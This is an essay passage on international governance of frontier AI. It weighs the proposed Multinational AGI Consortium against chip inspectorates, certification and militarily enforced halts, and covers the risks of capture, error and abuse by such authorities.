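Some proposals would put frontier AI under international control. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggest that one international laboratory develop the most advanced AI while member countries ban everyone else from doing so. Like the Baruch Plan, this would make violations easy to recognise. It would also end the race to develop advanced AI, at least among members.

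But whoever controlled that laboratory might have better tools for hacking, persuasion and weapons research than any government. A group that captured the organisation could be very hard to remove, which could make this worse than a coup in one country. Honest mistakes would also be serious. Other regulators could ground the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA, but nobody could overrule a single authority that wrongly approved an AI model. If it wrongly refused a model, nobody could demonstrate the benefits that had been lost.

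An inspectorate that only counts chips and checks workloads is less dangerous than an authority with a powerful model of its own, but it could still be abused. Inspectors might spy for their governments, and a country could use accusations of cheating to hold back a competitor. Authoritarian members might also try to add political speech to the list of forbidden risks.

A treaty could limit these powers by restricting them to a few named physical dangers, letting members appeal to independent judges and requiring governments to renew the authority's mandate every few years. Certification spreads power most widely, since national regulators would still decide on individual models, but it leaves a reckless great power the most freedom. A halt backed by military force would restrain such a state more, but it would require the most trust in whoever decided when to attack a data centre.
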